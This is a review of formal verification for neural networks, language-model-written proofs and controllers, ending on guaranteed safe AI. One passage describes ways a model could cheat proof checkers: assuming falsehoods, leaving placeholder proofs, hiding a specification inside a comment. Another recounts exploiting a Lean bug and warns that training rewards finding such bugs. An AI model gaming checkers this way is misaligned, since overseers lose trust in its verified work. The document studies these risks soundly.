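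*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) describes a related problem with a model of GPT-2's size. Somani tried to find a circuit, a small set of connected parts that performs one task, and prove that it works. One task was to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. Circuits extracted from the trained model were repeatedly almost right, but failed on some prompts that had not been used to find them. The other task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, takes essentially the same algorithm, but the extracted circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

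Somani therefore built a circuit that could be verified. The model already used simpler attention and activation functions than GPT-2. Somani removed its normalisation steps and replaced an attention head with a short program that computes where to attend from the tokens and their positions. Further training adjusted only the weights that carry the program's result onwards. Together, the changes to the architecture raised the model's prediction loss from 3.134 to 3.206, and most of that increase came before the normalisation was removed. The finished circuit has three connections, which lead from the input through the first block's small neural network and the program to the output.

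For a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, a solver confirmed in about 67 seconds that the circuit always chooses the right quotation mark and that irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect its choice. It also confirmed that removing any of the connections changes some answers. One could check all this by running the circuit on each prompt. The solver does nearly the same thing, but with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

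The remaining property covers infinitely many points. It states that the choice stays the same if every number in the last list of internal values, r, moves by up to 0.01. Without normalisation, the score of a token t is a linear function of r, with weights uₜ. If the right token y leads the wrong one by a margin m, moving each entry of r by up to ε can reduce the lead by at most ε times the sum of the differences between their weights. So the choice is safe exactly when

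m > ε Σᵢ |u_y,ᵢ − uₜ,ᵢ|.

For the most fragile of the 1,280 prompts, this holds up to ε = 0.01515.

The proof is exact but narrow. It compares two tokens rather than the whole vocabulary, introduces the perturbation only at the last step, and covers the circuit with the rest of the model switched off. Somani states that the proof applies to a constructed object, not the original model, and gives an example of a prompt outside the list where that object fails.

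In a much smaller model, of about 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced an attention head with a program and retrained everything. The model recovered its performance by using other paths, and the program was no longer needed. A part can therefore be provably correct and have no influence on the answer. Freezing all the other weights stops training from creating new paths around the program, but it doesn't remove the ones that already exist.

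### Replacing the model with an automaton

The reduction in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* would avoid bounding layers. It uses the fact that attention outputs a weighted average, which one can compute with running totals. If the first token has weight 1 and value 10, the total weight is 1 and the average is 10. If the next has weight 3 and value 20, the total becomes 4 and the average (1 × 10 + 3 × 20)/4 = 17.5. The published version divides by the total again at the end, which would give 4.375, but removing that division fixes the error.

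The next step compresses the table of outputs described earlier into an automaton. If the table is regular enough, the automaton reproduces the model exactly on texts up to a chosen length. Otherwise, the error depends on how much information the compression loses.

The construction covers only a single attention layer and treats the last token as known from the start. In a real model, each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones, so the running totals would have to start again. The simplified model also has no information about positions, so it can't detect the order of the words before the last one. It gives the same result for "the dog bit the man today" and "the man bit the dog today". In a model with more layers, each token's values would also depend on the text before it, which the construction doesn't handle. The paper's proofs are sketches, and the exponential amount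 of computation required prevented any test on a real transformer. The result is much weaker evidence than a bound on an actual layer of GPT-2.

### From one layer to the whole model

Ladner and Althoff propose a way to connect proofs about separate layers. They choose a box Bₖ of possible inputs for each block k of the model, starting with a box B₁ that contains all the rewordings of a sentence. For each block, the verifier computes a set Eₖ(Bₖ) that encloses all its possible outputs, and checks whether

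Eₖ(Bₖ) ⊆ Bₖ₊₁,

meaning that the enclosure fits inside the next block's box. If every check succeeds, the internal values for every rewording must stay inside the boxes from the first block to the last. The proofs about individual layers then all apply to them, and no verifier ever has to handle the whole model at once.

At present the checks fail because the boxes come from running the model on particular rewordings. They contain the values from those runs but not everything the previous block's enclosure allows. Ladner and Althoff describe the sets as "a bit too small" and say that the box at layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, is five times too small. Their figures suggest that the difference matters a great deal, since the median limit on the retrained autoencoder's error rose from about 95 to about 18,000 when the radius of the boxes rose from 0.1 to 0.5. A larger box at layer 6 also means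 a larger enclosure to fit into layer 7.

They suggest giving the verifier more time, or retraining some of the model's blocks so that their outputs vary less. Retraining looks more promising, since it helped with the autoencoders, but the proof would then be about a different model. The NeuralSAT team's *ZonoGPT* appears to have a similar goal.

Zhang and colleagues carry the analysis through to GPT-2's output by approximating all 12 blocks at once. For 50 inputs, they report that the most likely next token stays the same in 98% of cases with ε = 0.0005 and in 40% with ε = 0.002. Of the results here, this comes closest to covering a whole language model, but it too depends on sampling. They use 20 sampled points to estimate how far the final internal values can move, then double the estimate. When they multiplied it by 1.5 instead, attacks overturned two of the certificates. With doubling,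 they found no failures in 150 tests, which is encouraging but does not rule them out.

A valid proof of this kind would still cover only one token. If the software always picks the most likely token, and that token is provably the same throughout the box, a verifier could append it and repeat the proof for the next one. A 100-token answer would need 100 such proofs in a row. If the software picks tokens at random, or if one proof fails, the verifier has to follow several possible continuations.

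Before any of that, Ladner and Althoff's plan requires a proof that everything one block can output lies within the set for which the next block's proof holds. None of these papers proves this from the first block to the last for a trained language model, even one as small as GPT-2 and even when the only inputs are rewordings of a single sentence.

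## Building models that can be verified

People who argue that language models can't be formally verified usually assume that the model is fixed and consider only whether any verifier could handle it. The realist case depends on this assumption, though nobody defends it as a premise. A developer who wants a proof can also change the model, and it takes experiments to find out how much that helps and what the drawbacks are.

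One of the competition's benchmarks shows that how hard a network is to verify depends on more than the function it computes. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that turns a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It alters neurons whose inputs always have the same sign, so that a verifier has to consider both signs. Verification researchers also make networks easier to verify. For an object detection benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of a well-known model with a much smaller network. For a database lookup benchmark, the team and its collaborators trained a single large network to do the work of a tree of networks, because verifiers handle the step that chooses between those networks badly or not at all.

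### Training a network to be provable

Certified training, the idea behind Ladner and Althoff's retrained autoencoders, makes the verifier's bounds part of what the network learns from. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer. Certified training also pushes a box of inputs around each example through the network. It then takes the lowest score the bounds allow for the right class and the highest they allow for every other class, and calculates the loss for that worst case. Kaulen trained his networks for the 2026 competition with a method called MTL-IBP, whose loss has the form

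(1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound.

Here L_attack is the loss on the worst input that a quick attack can find, L_bound is the loss on the worst scores that interval arithmetic allows, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Interval bounds come from simple calculations with the weights, so the training procedure can calculate how to change each weight to tighten the bounds.

Suppose part of a network passes on a value x between −1 and 1 by computing 3x − 2x. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −5 to 5. If the weights change from 3 and 2 to 1 and 0, the output is the same, but the computed range narrows to between −1 and 1. Ordinary training doesn't favour the second version, whereas the bound term rewards it. The bound term also penalises useful calculations that rely on large weights partly cancelling out, which makes the network less accurate.

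Kaulen's results show the difference in certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proves that the answer stays the same when each colour value changes by up to a given radius.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
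| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary classifiers usually get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right. Certified training at a radius of 8/255 lowers that accuracy by about 40 percentage points, and the user gets a proof for only about a third of the images. At 2/255, the loss is between 10 and 15 points.

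Kaulen argues that verification time has become a major bottleneck. This is much more true of the smaller radius than the larger one. If α,β-CROWN could have proved every unsettled case for the wide network at 2/255, certified accuracy would have risen from about 60% to about 75%. At 8/255, a perfect verifier could have added less than 1.5 points. The networks trained for the larger radius are fairly easy to verify, but they aren't very good at recognising images.

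### A limit on sensitivity

A developer can also design a network to have a small Lipschitz constant, the limit on sensitivity that tends to be far too loose when someone computes it for an ordinary trained model. In symbols, a function f has a Lipschitz bound L if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂.

As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, a classifier with a known bound hardly needs a verifier. With ordinary straight-line distance, its answer cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

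(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

If the two scores are 5 and 3 and L is 1, the guaranteed distance is about 1.41. Running the network once gives both scores, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes image classifiers of this kind with up to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. The layers rotate or reflect lists of numbers, move some values to neighbouring positions in the image, and replace some values with their absolute values. None of these operations can move two inputs further apart. The design avoids attention, which has no comparably simple limit on how far apart it can move two inputs.

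On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reached 85.0% accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy, compared with 76.3% and 62.6% for one of the better methods from 2021. With extra synthetic training images, a larger version reached 92.7% and 81.7%. These figures are not comparable with Kaulen's because the radius here, 36/255, limits the combined change to the whole image. If all 3,072 colour values change equally, each can change by only about two thirds of a step on a 255-step scale.

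ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, is harder. The 2-billion-parameter model classified 57.0% of images correctly, with 41.2% certified, while the best ordinary classifiers get about 90% right. An earlier model with 86 million parameters and extra training images had reached 40.7% certified accuracy. The gain was larger at a radius of 1, where certified accuracy rose from 14.2% to 22.4%.

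Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried the same idea on language models. Standard attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs, so they scaled its scores down further. They also removed the normalisation steps and capped how much each table of weights could stretch a list of numbers. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, so even if the block has a bound of 1, the sum can have a bound of 2, and ten such blocks in a row can reach 1,024. Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the bound at 1 as long as the internal values stay small.

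They trained models with 145 million parameters on text from the internet. The ordinary model they used for comparison predicted the next token correctly 39.4% of the time. A model with a bound of 10 reached 21.2%, and was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary model. With looser caps on the weights, accuracy rose to 36.5% and the bound to 10¹¹⁰. To match the ordinary model, they needed four times as much training text and had to accept a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The guaranteed distance for that model is far smaller than the smallest positive number 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

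The model's true sensitivity is probably much lower than its enormous bound. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A better way of calculating the bound might therefore give a much more useful guarantee.

Even a bound of 10 guarantees very little about text. The embeddings in these models have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. Two embeddings of that size that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart, so replacing one word with another could move the next-token scores by up to about 14 on the same measure, which is enough to change almost any prediction. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a more natural way to measure the distance between two texts, by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The LipsLev method trains classifiers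 with a bound of 1 on this measure, so it can be guaranteed that a few typing errors won't change the answer. But LipsLev is for convolutional classifiers, not transformers that generate text.

Progress on transformers has so far been mostly theoretical. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a design with a provable bound of 1, but the bound covers only changes to the query while the rest of the context stays fixed. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

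### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build models that people could read. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

One task, similar to the one in Somani's work, was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. In the sparse model, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies the type to the place where the text has to end. The whole circuit has nine connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

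The evidence for these circuits is experimental. Gao and colleagues froze everything outside a circuit at its average value and found that the model could still do the task. When they froze the circuit instead, performance collapsed. They also predicted a failure by reading a circuit. One model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The model did close long nested lists incorrectly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

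Nobody involved proved anything about these models for a whole set of inputs, but the models should be easier to verify. Each sum has fewer numbers, so errors in the bounds accumulate less. The small, noisy weights that caused problems for Gross and colleagues' compact proofs are also mostly gone. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

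A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they consider such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to learn what to look for in larger ones. They also suggest training a sparse stand-in for a large model on one narrow but important matter, such as deception or when to refuse a request.

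### Networks written from a specification

A developer can also set a network's weights without training it. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn a plain-language specification into a program that sets every weight of a small network. They then tried to prove that the network gives exactly the right answer for every input in a stated set. They succeeded for 12 of 15 networks, which ranged from 127 to about 195,000 weights. One of the 12 first needed a correction, because a wrong constant had shifted the day of the week it gave by one for every date.

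One network checks the final digit of 16-digit card numbers. There are 10¹⁶ possible inputs, but the proof takes only about a tenth of a second because it goes through the digits one at a time and tracks just 145 intermediate states. Another network finds shortest paths in graphs. It passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but the proof showed that it is correct only for distances up to 4,096.

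These proofs also account for rounding. Most of the weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions, and the sums are small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to compute exactly, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. For the few networks with other weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the rounding error. The guarantees no longer hold if the hardware switches to a less precise format to save time.

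In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks for 30 new specifications, and 25 were certified on the first attempt. The other five, which calculate taxes, came within 11 cents of the correct amount in one test of every whole-dollar amount up to $2 million, but only one was proven to keep its error below a dollar regardless of the order of additions.

The networks lose no accuracy on their tasks, and some can do tasks that trained networks failed to learn. Trained networks of the same shape, for example, still did no better than chance at checking card numbers after more than 10 million examples. But each of the certified networks follows a rule that someone can write down exactly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler when the rule is all one needs. They see a use for such networks on devices that can run only neural networks, or inside models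 that mix learned and exact parts. They did not certify a transformer. A certified network would also reproduce any mistake in its specification.

### Whether the price can fall

On one reading of these results, no leading developer would adopt a model built to be verified. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* judges the certificates for limits on sensitivity too weak to justify the lost ability. A company that sells a general assistant could hardly switch to a model that predicts the next word about half as well, or costs hundreds of times as much to run, if its competitors did not.

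The drawbacks of verifiable models may instead be large because few people have tried to reduce them. The ordinary model in Newhouse and colleagues' comparison takes about three minutes to train on a machine with eight graphics processors, which is very little by industry standards. Gao and colleagues list several ways to make sparse training more efficient, including software that makes better use of the zeros. LipNeXt also shows that a new design can improve accuracy and certified accuracy together. On a subset of ImageNet, its certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times as wide, with no sign of levelling off.

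But more effort doesn't always help. Kaulen's best networks in 2026 still used a 2024 training method, and their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly when they were made wider. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the inefficiency of sparse models to fundamental constraints, so they expect improvements but not a sparse model that can compete with the largest ordinary ones.

The second reading is plausible for limits on sensitivity, at least in image classifiers, where several years of work have brought clear progress. For language models, there are too few results to show a trend. What developers would gain is also uncertain, since a small Lipschitz bound does not make a chatbot honest and a readable circuit still needs a proof. The realist case therefore wrongly assumes that the model is fixed, but nobody has yet built a general-purpose language model that is somewhat less capable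 but allows a useful proof about its answers.

Building small models for narrow jobs is a more promising use. A sparse model that only decides whether to pass a request on, for example, could do without most of a chatbot's abilities. A realist could welcome that too, because a small network with one well-defined job is much like the controllers researchers already verify.

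## Verifying code and controllers instead

Realists would leave the language model unverified and prove things about other parts of the system, usually ordinary code and the small controllers that steer machines. Code has become a much more attractive target since 2025 because language models can now write a program and the proof that it is correct.

### Programs that come with proofs

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, include a small example in which the program has to add two binary numbers, a and b, each stored as a list of digits with the units first. The specification defines the number that a list stands for as

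value(d₀, d₁, d₂, ...) = d₀ + 2d₁ + 4d₂ + ...

It then requires every digit of the result to be 0 or 1, and

value(result) = value(a) + value(b).

A language model might meet this specification with the method children learn at school, which adds the digits in each position and carries the overflow to the next. To prove that the method works for lists of any length, the model needs an equation that stays true throughout. If c is the carry after k positions, a suitable one is

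value(first k digits of result) + 2ᵏc = value(first k digits of a) + value(first k digits of b).

At the start, both sides of the equation are 0. In the next position, the program picks a digit r and a new carry c′ so that r + 2c′ = aₖ + bₖ + c. Multiplying this by 2ᵏ, adding it to the equation above and cancelling 2ᵏc gives the same equation for k + 1 positions. After the last position, the program writes the final carry as the top digit, and the equation becomes the specification.

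A separate program, the proof checker, then goes through the argument and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The check is the same whether the model was brilliant, careless or trying to deceive. People have to trust the checker and read the specification, but they don't have to trust the model or even read the code it wrote.

How much they have to trust depends on the tool. In Lean, a proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks them all. In Dafny and Verus, the author adds hints such as the equation above, and an automated solver fills in the rest. This is usually easier, but it means trusting the solver, which is a much larger program than the kernel. Solvers are also fast when the questions are simple. According to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a blog post from the software verification company Galois, Amazon's cloud storage service runs a solver a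 billion times a day as part of its security controls.

### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. A model usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after a failure.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
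| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The study's headline figures are in the last column, but a developer using only one model would have got the results in the middle column. The models often had trouble with the proof but rarely with the code. Verus was harder than Dafny partly because its programs use fixed-size integers, so a proof has to rule out overflow. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

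These results come from the models available in September 2025, and scores were already rising quickly. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the model only has to add the hints needed to verify an existing program, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Opus 4.1.

Success is much rarer when the model starts from a description in ordinary language and has to write the specification as well. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system in which seven agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, plan, specify, write and prove a program. On 687 programming problems in Rust, 7.79% of its attempts succeeded from start to finish. The best previously published result was 5.51%, from GPT-5.5, although the two systems had different numbers of attempts and different chances to repair mistakes. The problems also differ from those in the 2025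 benchmark, so the gap between 82% and 8% doesn't measure how much harder the task becomes when the model must write the specification. But the lower figure is a reason not to treat 82% as the share of ordinary programming that AI can already verify.

### The falling cost of proof

The strongest evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce comes from mathematics. Fifteen people took six years to put the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is about the symmetries of finite objects, into a form that a computer could check. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AI system that did the same for this theorem and three others in about seven months, writing more than 994,000 lines of code.

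In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library it builds on. The researcher in charge only occasionally told the agents what to do next. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which others.

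The agents produced about six billion tokens of output. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, that output would cost $150,000, not including the cost of input tokens. Employing a team of 15 people for six years costs far more.

In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The formalization took 24 days and 43.1 million lines, and it exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a different route around the most substantial of these, which was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The checker therefore caught problems that expert readers had missed, which is what we want from it when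 an AI model writes the proof.

These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the drop in cost, because the new projects could build on libraries that took years to write. Line counts are also a poor measure of quality. Anthropic notes in its guide to the Fermat proof that about 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate, and that Mathlib would not accept the proof as it stands. But even after a large correction, the cost would still have fallen enormously within a few years. Most proofs about software also need far less ingenuity than proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

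A more important difference between software and mathematics is that hardly any useful program comes with a short, universally agreed statement of what it should do. Fermat's Last Theorem has such a statement, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents had proved exactly the one already in Mathlib.

### What a checker will accept

A checker accepts a program that meets its specification, even if the specification is bad. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes with a valid proof, even though the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

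Errors of this kind are fairly common. Bursuc and colleagues read five successful solutions for each language and source of tasks, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. They also had to guard against cheating. A model could make Dafny assume something false, from which anything follows, or use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It could also open a comment in one part of a file and close it in another, so that the checker would skip the specification in between, but no model tried this.

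A verifier's acceptance rate can also be high when few programs state a real requirement. Vempaty and colleagues reran another group's 2025 method with Opus 4.7 on 164 short Python problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no requirement on their output, so Dafny checked basic properties, such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether it does what the problem asks. Only 1.9% stated a requirement that used a definition from the specification.

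The other 98% aren't necessarily wrong. A sensible requirement written directly into the program would also fail this test, and the method's instructions didn't call for requirements on the output. The low figure mostly shows that "Dafny accepted it" is a bad summary of what someone has proved. Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects programs without such a link to the specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs in one set of problems and 14.8% in another still failed tests withheld from it. Most of those failures presumably come from specifications that don't capture the problem, though faulty tools or tests could also cause them.

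Mistakes in the checking software are rarer but harder to notice. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security company found in Lean while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The bug affected a function that extracts part of a string. If the starting position is astronomically high, Lean's mathematical definition of the function gives an empty string, but the compiled function returned the whole string. An optional feature lets proofs rely on compiled code, which made it possible to prove that the two strings were equal. From this contradiction, the company derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

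The kernel itself was sound, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, including the extra one that the faulty feature adds. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't rely on that feature. But training an AI model to get proofs accepted also rewards it for finding such bugs, and models are now good at finding them.

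The same mismatch is more serious for software than for mathematics, because people run software. A programmer could have correctly proved that a program returns an empty string in this case, and the compiled program would still have returned the whole string. The theorem is about the program's mathematical definition, and it holds for the compiled program only if the compiler, the libraries and the processor all behave as the proof assumes. Engineers can verify some of those parts too and keep the unverified remainder small, but they can't eliminate it.

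None of these problems is a reason to prefer unverified code for a component with a clear job. A proof rules out whole classes of bugs even if the specification covers only part of what people want. Reading a page of specification is also much less work than reading thousands of lines of AI-written code.

### An aircraft controller with ten properties

Controllers are usually easier to specify than programs. ACAS Xu, mentioned earlier, is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *SpecRepair* (2021) lists the system's five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to the controller's own aircraft, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system can advise "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its network scores each option, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

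There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine estimates of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

Engineers wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, one of them is that if the intruder is distant and much slower than the controller's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit. Katz and colleagues state it with distances in feet and speeds in feet per second:

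if distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60, then score("clear of conflict") ≤ 1,500.

The distance is about 17 kilometres. Neither angle appears in the condition, so the property has to hold wherever the intruder is and whichever way it is flying.

Ladner and colleagues report that entrants in the 2026 competition had to settle 186 cases, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each. When researchers first attempted these problems, some of the checks took days and others never finished. In the competition, three tools settled every case within a limit of 116 seconds, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. SuperSimple, a minimal tool, settled half of the cases.

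How serious the 47 failures are depends on the property. The second property on the list concerns the same distant, slow intruder, and requires only that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst of the five scores. A violation could cause an unnecessary turn, but could hardly cause a collision with an aircraft 17 kilometres away. Katz and colleagues also tested that property on only 36 of the networks, whereas the competition applies it to all 45.

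The small number of inputs makes these proofs much easier. A verifier can cut the range of each of the five inputs into ten pieces, which gives 100,000 boxes, then check each box separately and cut the difficult ones further. With the 30 inputs of the competition's sentence classifier, the same cuts would give 10³⁰ boxes. It is also clear which input values the proof has to cover, because quantities such as an aircraft's speed have physical limits.

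### Putting the controller in a loop

All ten properties concern a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a whole series of decisions and on how the aircraft move in between. To prove something about that, researchers combine the network N with an equation f for the machine. If xₜ is the machine's state at time t, and wₜ stands for disturbances such as wind, then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, N(xₜ), wₜ).

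One approach is to compute reachable sets. The verifier starts with a set that contains every possible initial state, computes a set that encloses every state the machine could be in one step later, and repeats this. If none of the sets contains a crash state, the machine is safe for that many steps.

Suppose x is the error, in metres, in the gap that a car keeps to the car ahead. Every second the controller corrects half the error, and wind and bumps add at most 1 metre in either direction:

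xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u + w, where u = −xₜ/2 and −1 ≤ w ≤ 1.

If the error starts between −4 and 4, it lies between −3 and 3 after one second and between −2.5 and 2.5 after two. Since the range after one second fits inside the starting range, the same argument applies at every later step. Calculating the range for one second is therefore enough to prove that the error never leaves the starting range.

A verifier that bounds xₜ and u separately doesn't track that the correction always opposes the error, so it computes bounds of −7 to 7 after one second and −11.5 to 11.5 after two. This is the same loss of precision that affects deep networks, and it can get worse with every step of the loop. Tools such as CORA therefore use zonotopes.

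The other main approach is to find a Lyapunov function, V, which works rather like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and the verifier has to show that

V(f(x, N(x))) < V(x)

for every state x in some region other than the target. If V keeps falling and the machine can't leave the region, it settles at the target. For the car without disturbances, V(x) = x² works, because halving the error divides V by four. This approach needs no step-by-step simulation, but someone has to find a suitable V. Researchers now often train a second neural network to serve as V, which is safe because the verifier will reject a bad one.

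The competition has a benchmark of this kind for a small drone moving in two dimensions. Two tools settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. No other tool proved any. The combined network has only 275 parameters, so its size doesn't explain why the other tools failed.

Verification can also handle some controllers whose inputs are not simple numbers. One benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. In the benchmark, an image generator feeds the controller, so the combined network's only inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, and the real taxiway may look different.

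### What the physics leaves out

Each of these theorems assumes an equation for the world, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that equation. In the drone benchmark, the equation is a small neural network that researchers trained to approximate the drone's motion, so that verifiers would only have to handle simple functions. The proof covers this approximation, and someone has to show separately how closely a real drone follows it.

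*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) proves when advice is safe in ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. The proofs do not cover the neural networks. ACAS X starts with mild advice and strengthens it if the threat grows, so requiring every piece of advice to be safe for the rest of the encounter would be too strict. The proofs therefore also use the term "safeable" for advice that is safe or that later advice could still make safe. They assume that the two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal rate.

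*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) makes similar assumptions in an example with a shield, a verified program that blocks unsafe choices by an unverified one. It assumes that both aircraft keep a constant, known horizontal speed and that the intruder's vertical acceleration never exceeds 3 metres per second squared. The theorem doesn't apply if the intruder exceeds that limit. The example also assumes that an intruder following the collision avoidance rules won't climb towards an aircraft above it or descend towards one below. The system can infer from radio calls and the flight path whether the intruder is following the rules, so it doesn't always have to allow for the worst case.

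The assumptions become much more doubtful for a living body. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* discusses automated insulin pumps, where a model can use data from the pump and a sensor to learn how a patient's glucose responds to insulin. Meals, exercise and hormones also affect the glucose readings, but nobody measures these factors directly.

Even with exact equations, some answers depend on rounding. In the competition's new cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem had both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow this because a counterexample that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count against a proof. An engineer can avoid most such cases by requiring a slightly larger margin than the car needs.

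These limits are reasons to state the assumptions clearly. Engineers already rely on equations of motion, speed limits and safety margins when they design a machine without a neural network. A proof about the control loop requires few further assumptions, and it covers more combinations of circumstances than any test programme could.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this method from aircraft and drones to powerful AI in general. In September 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed provably safe AI. In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* set out a broader family of approaches that includes it. Its 17 co-authors include David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett. Barrett helped prove in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so at least one founder of neural network verification supports a programme in which most proofs are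 about something other than the networks themselves.

The proposal has three parts. A world model M describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification S describes which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof about a proposed plan or controller π. In symbols, the proof would have to establish something like

probability, according to M, that π violates S ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number that people have agreed to accept. The drone benchmark is a miniature version without the probabilities. The equation of motion is the world model, settling at the target is the specification, and α,β-CROWN is the verifier.

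A powerful AI model would write π and the proof, and perhaps help write the world model. Nobody would have to analyse the AI model's own weights. In an online discussion, one advocate described this as forcing the AI to supply a program, a control policy or a simple network, and a proof that this output meets the safety requirements. An AI that couldn't do so should not act in a dangerous setting. This is the strongest version of the case for substitutes, because it would use proofs about code and controllers to restrict the AI model itself.

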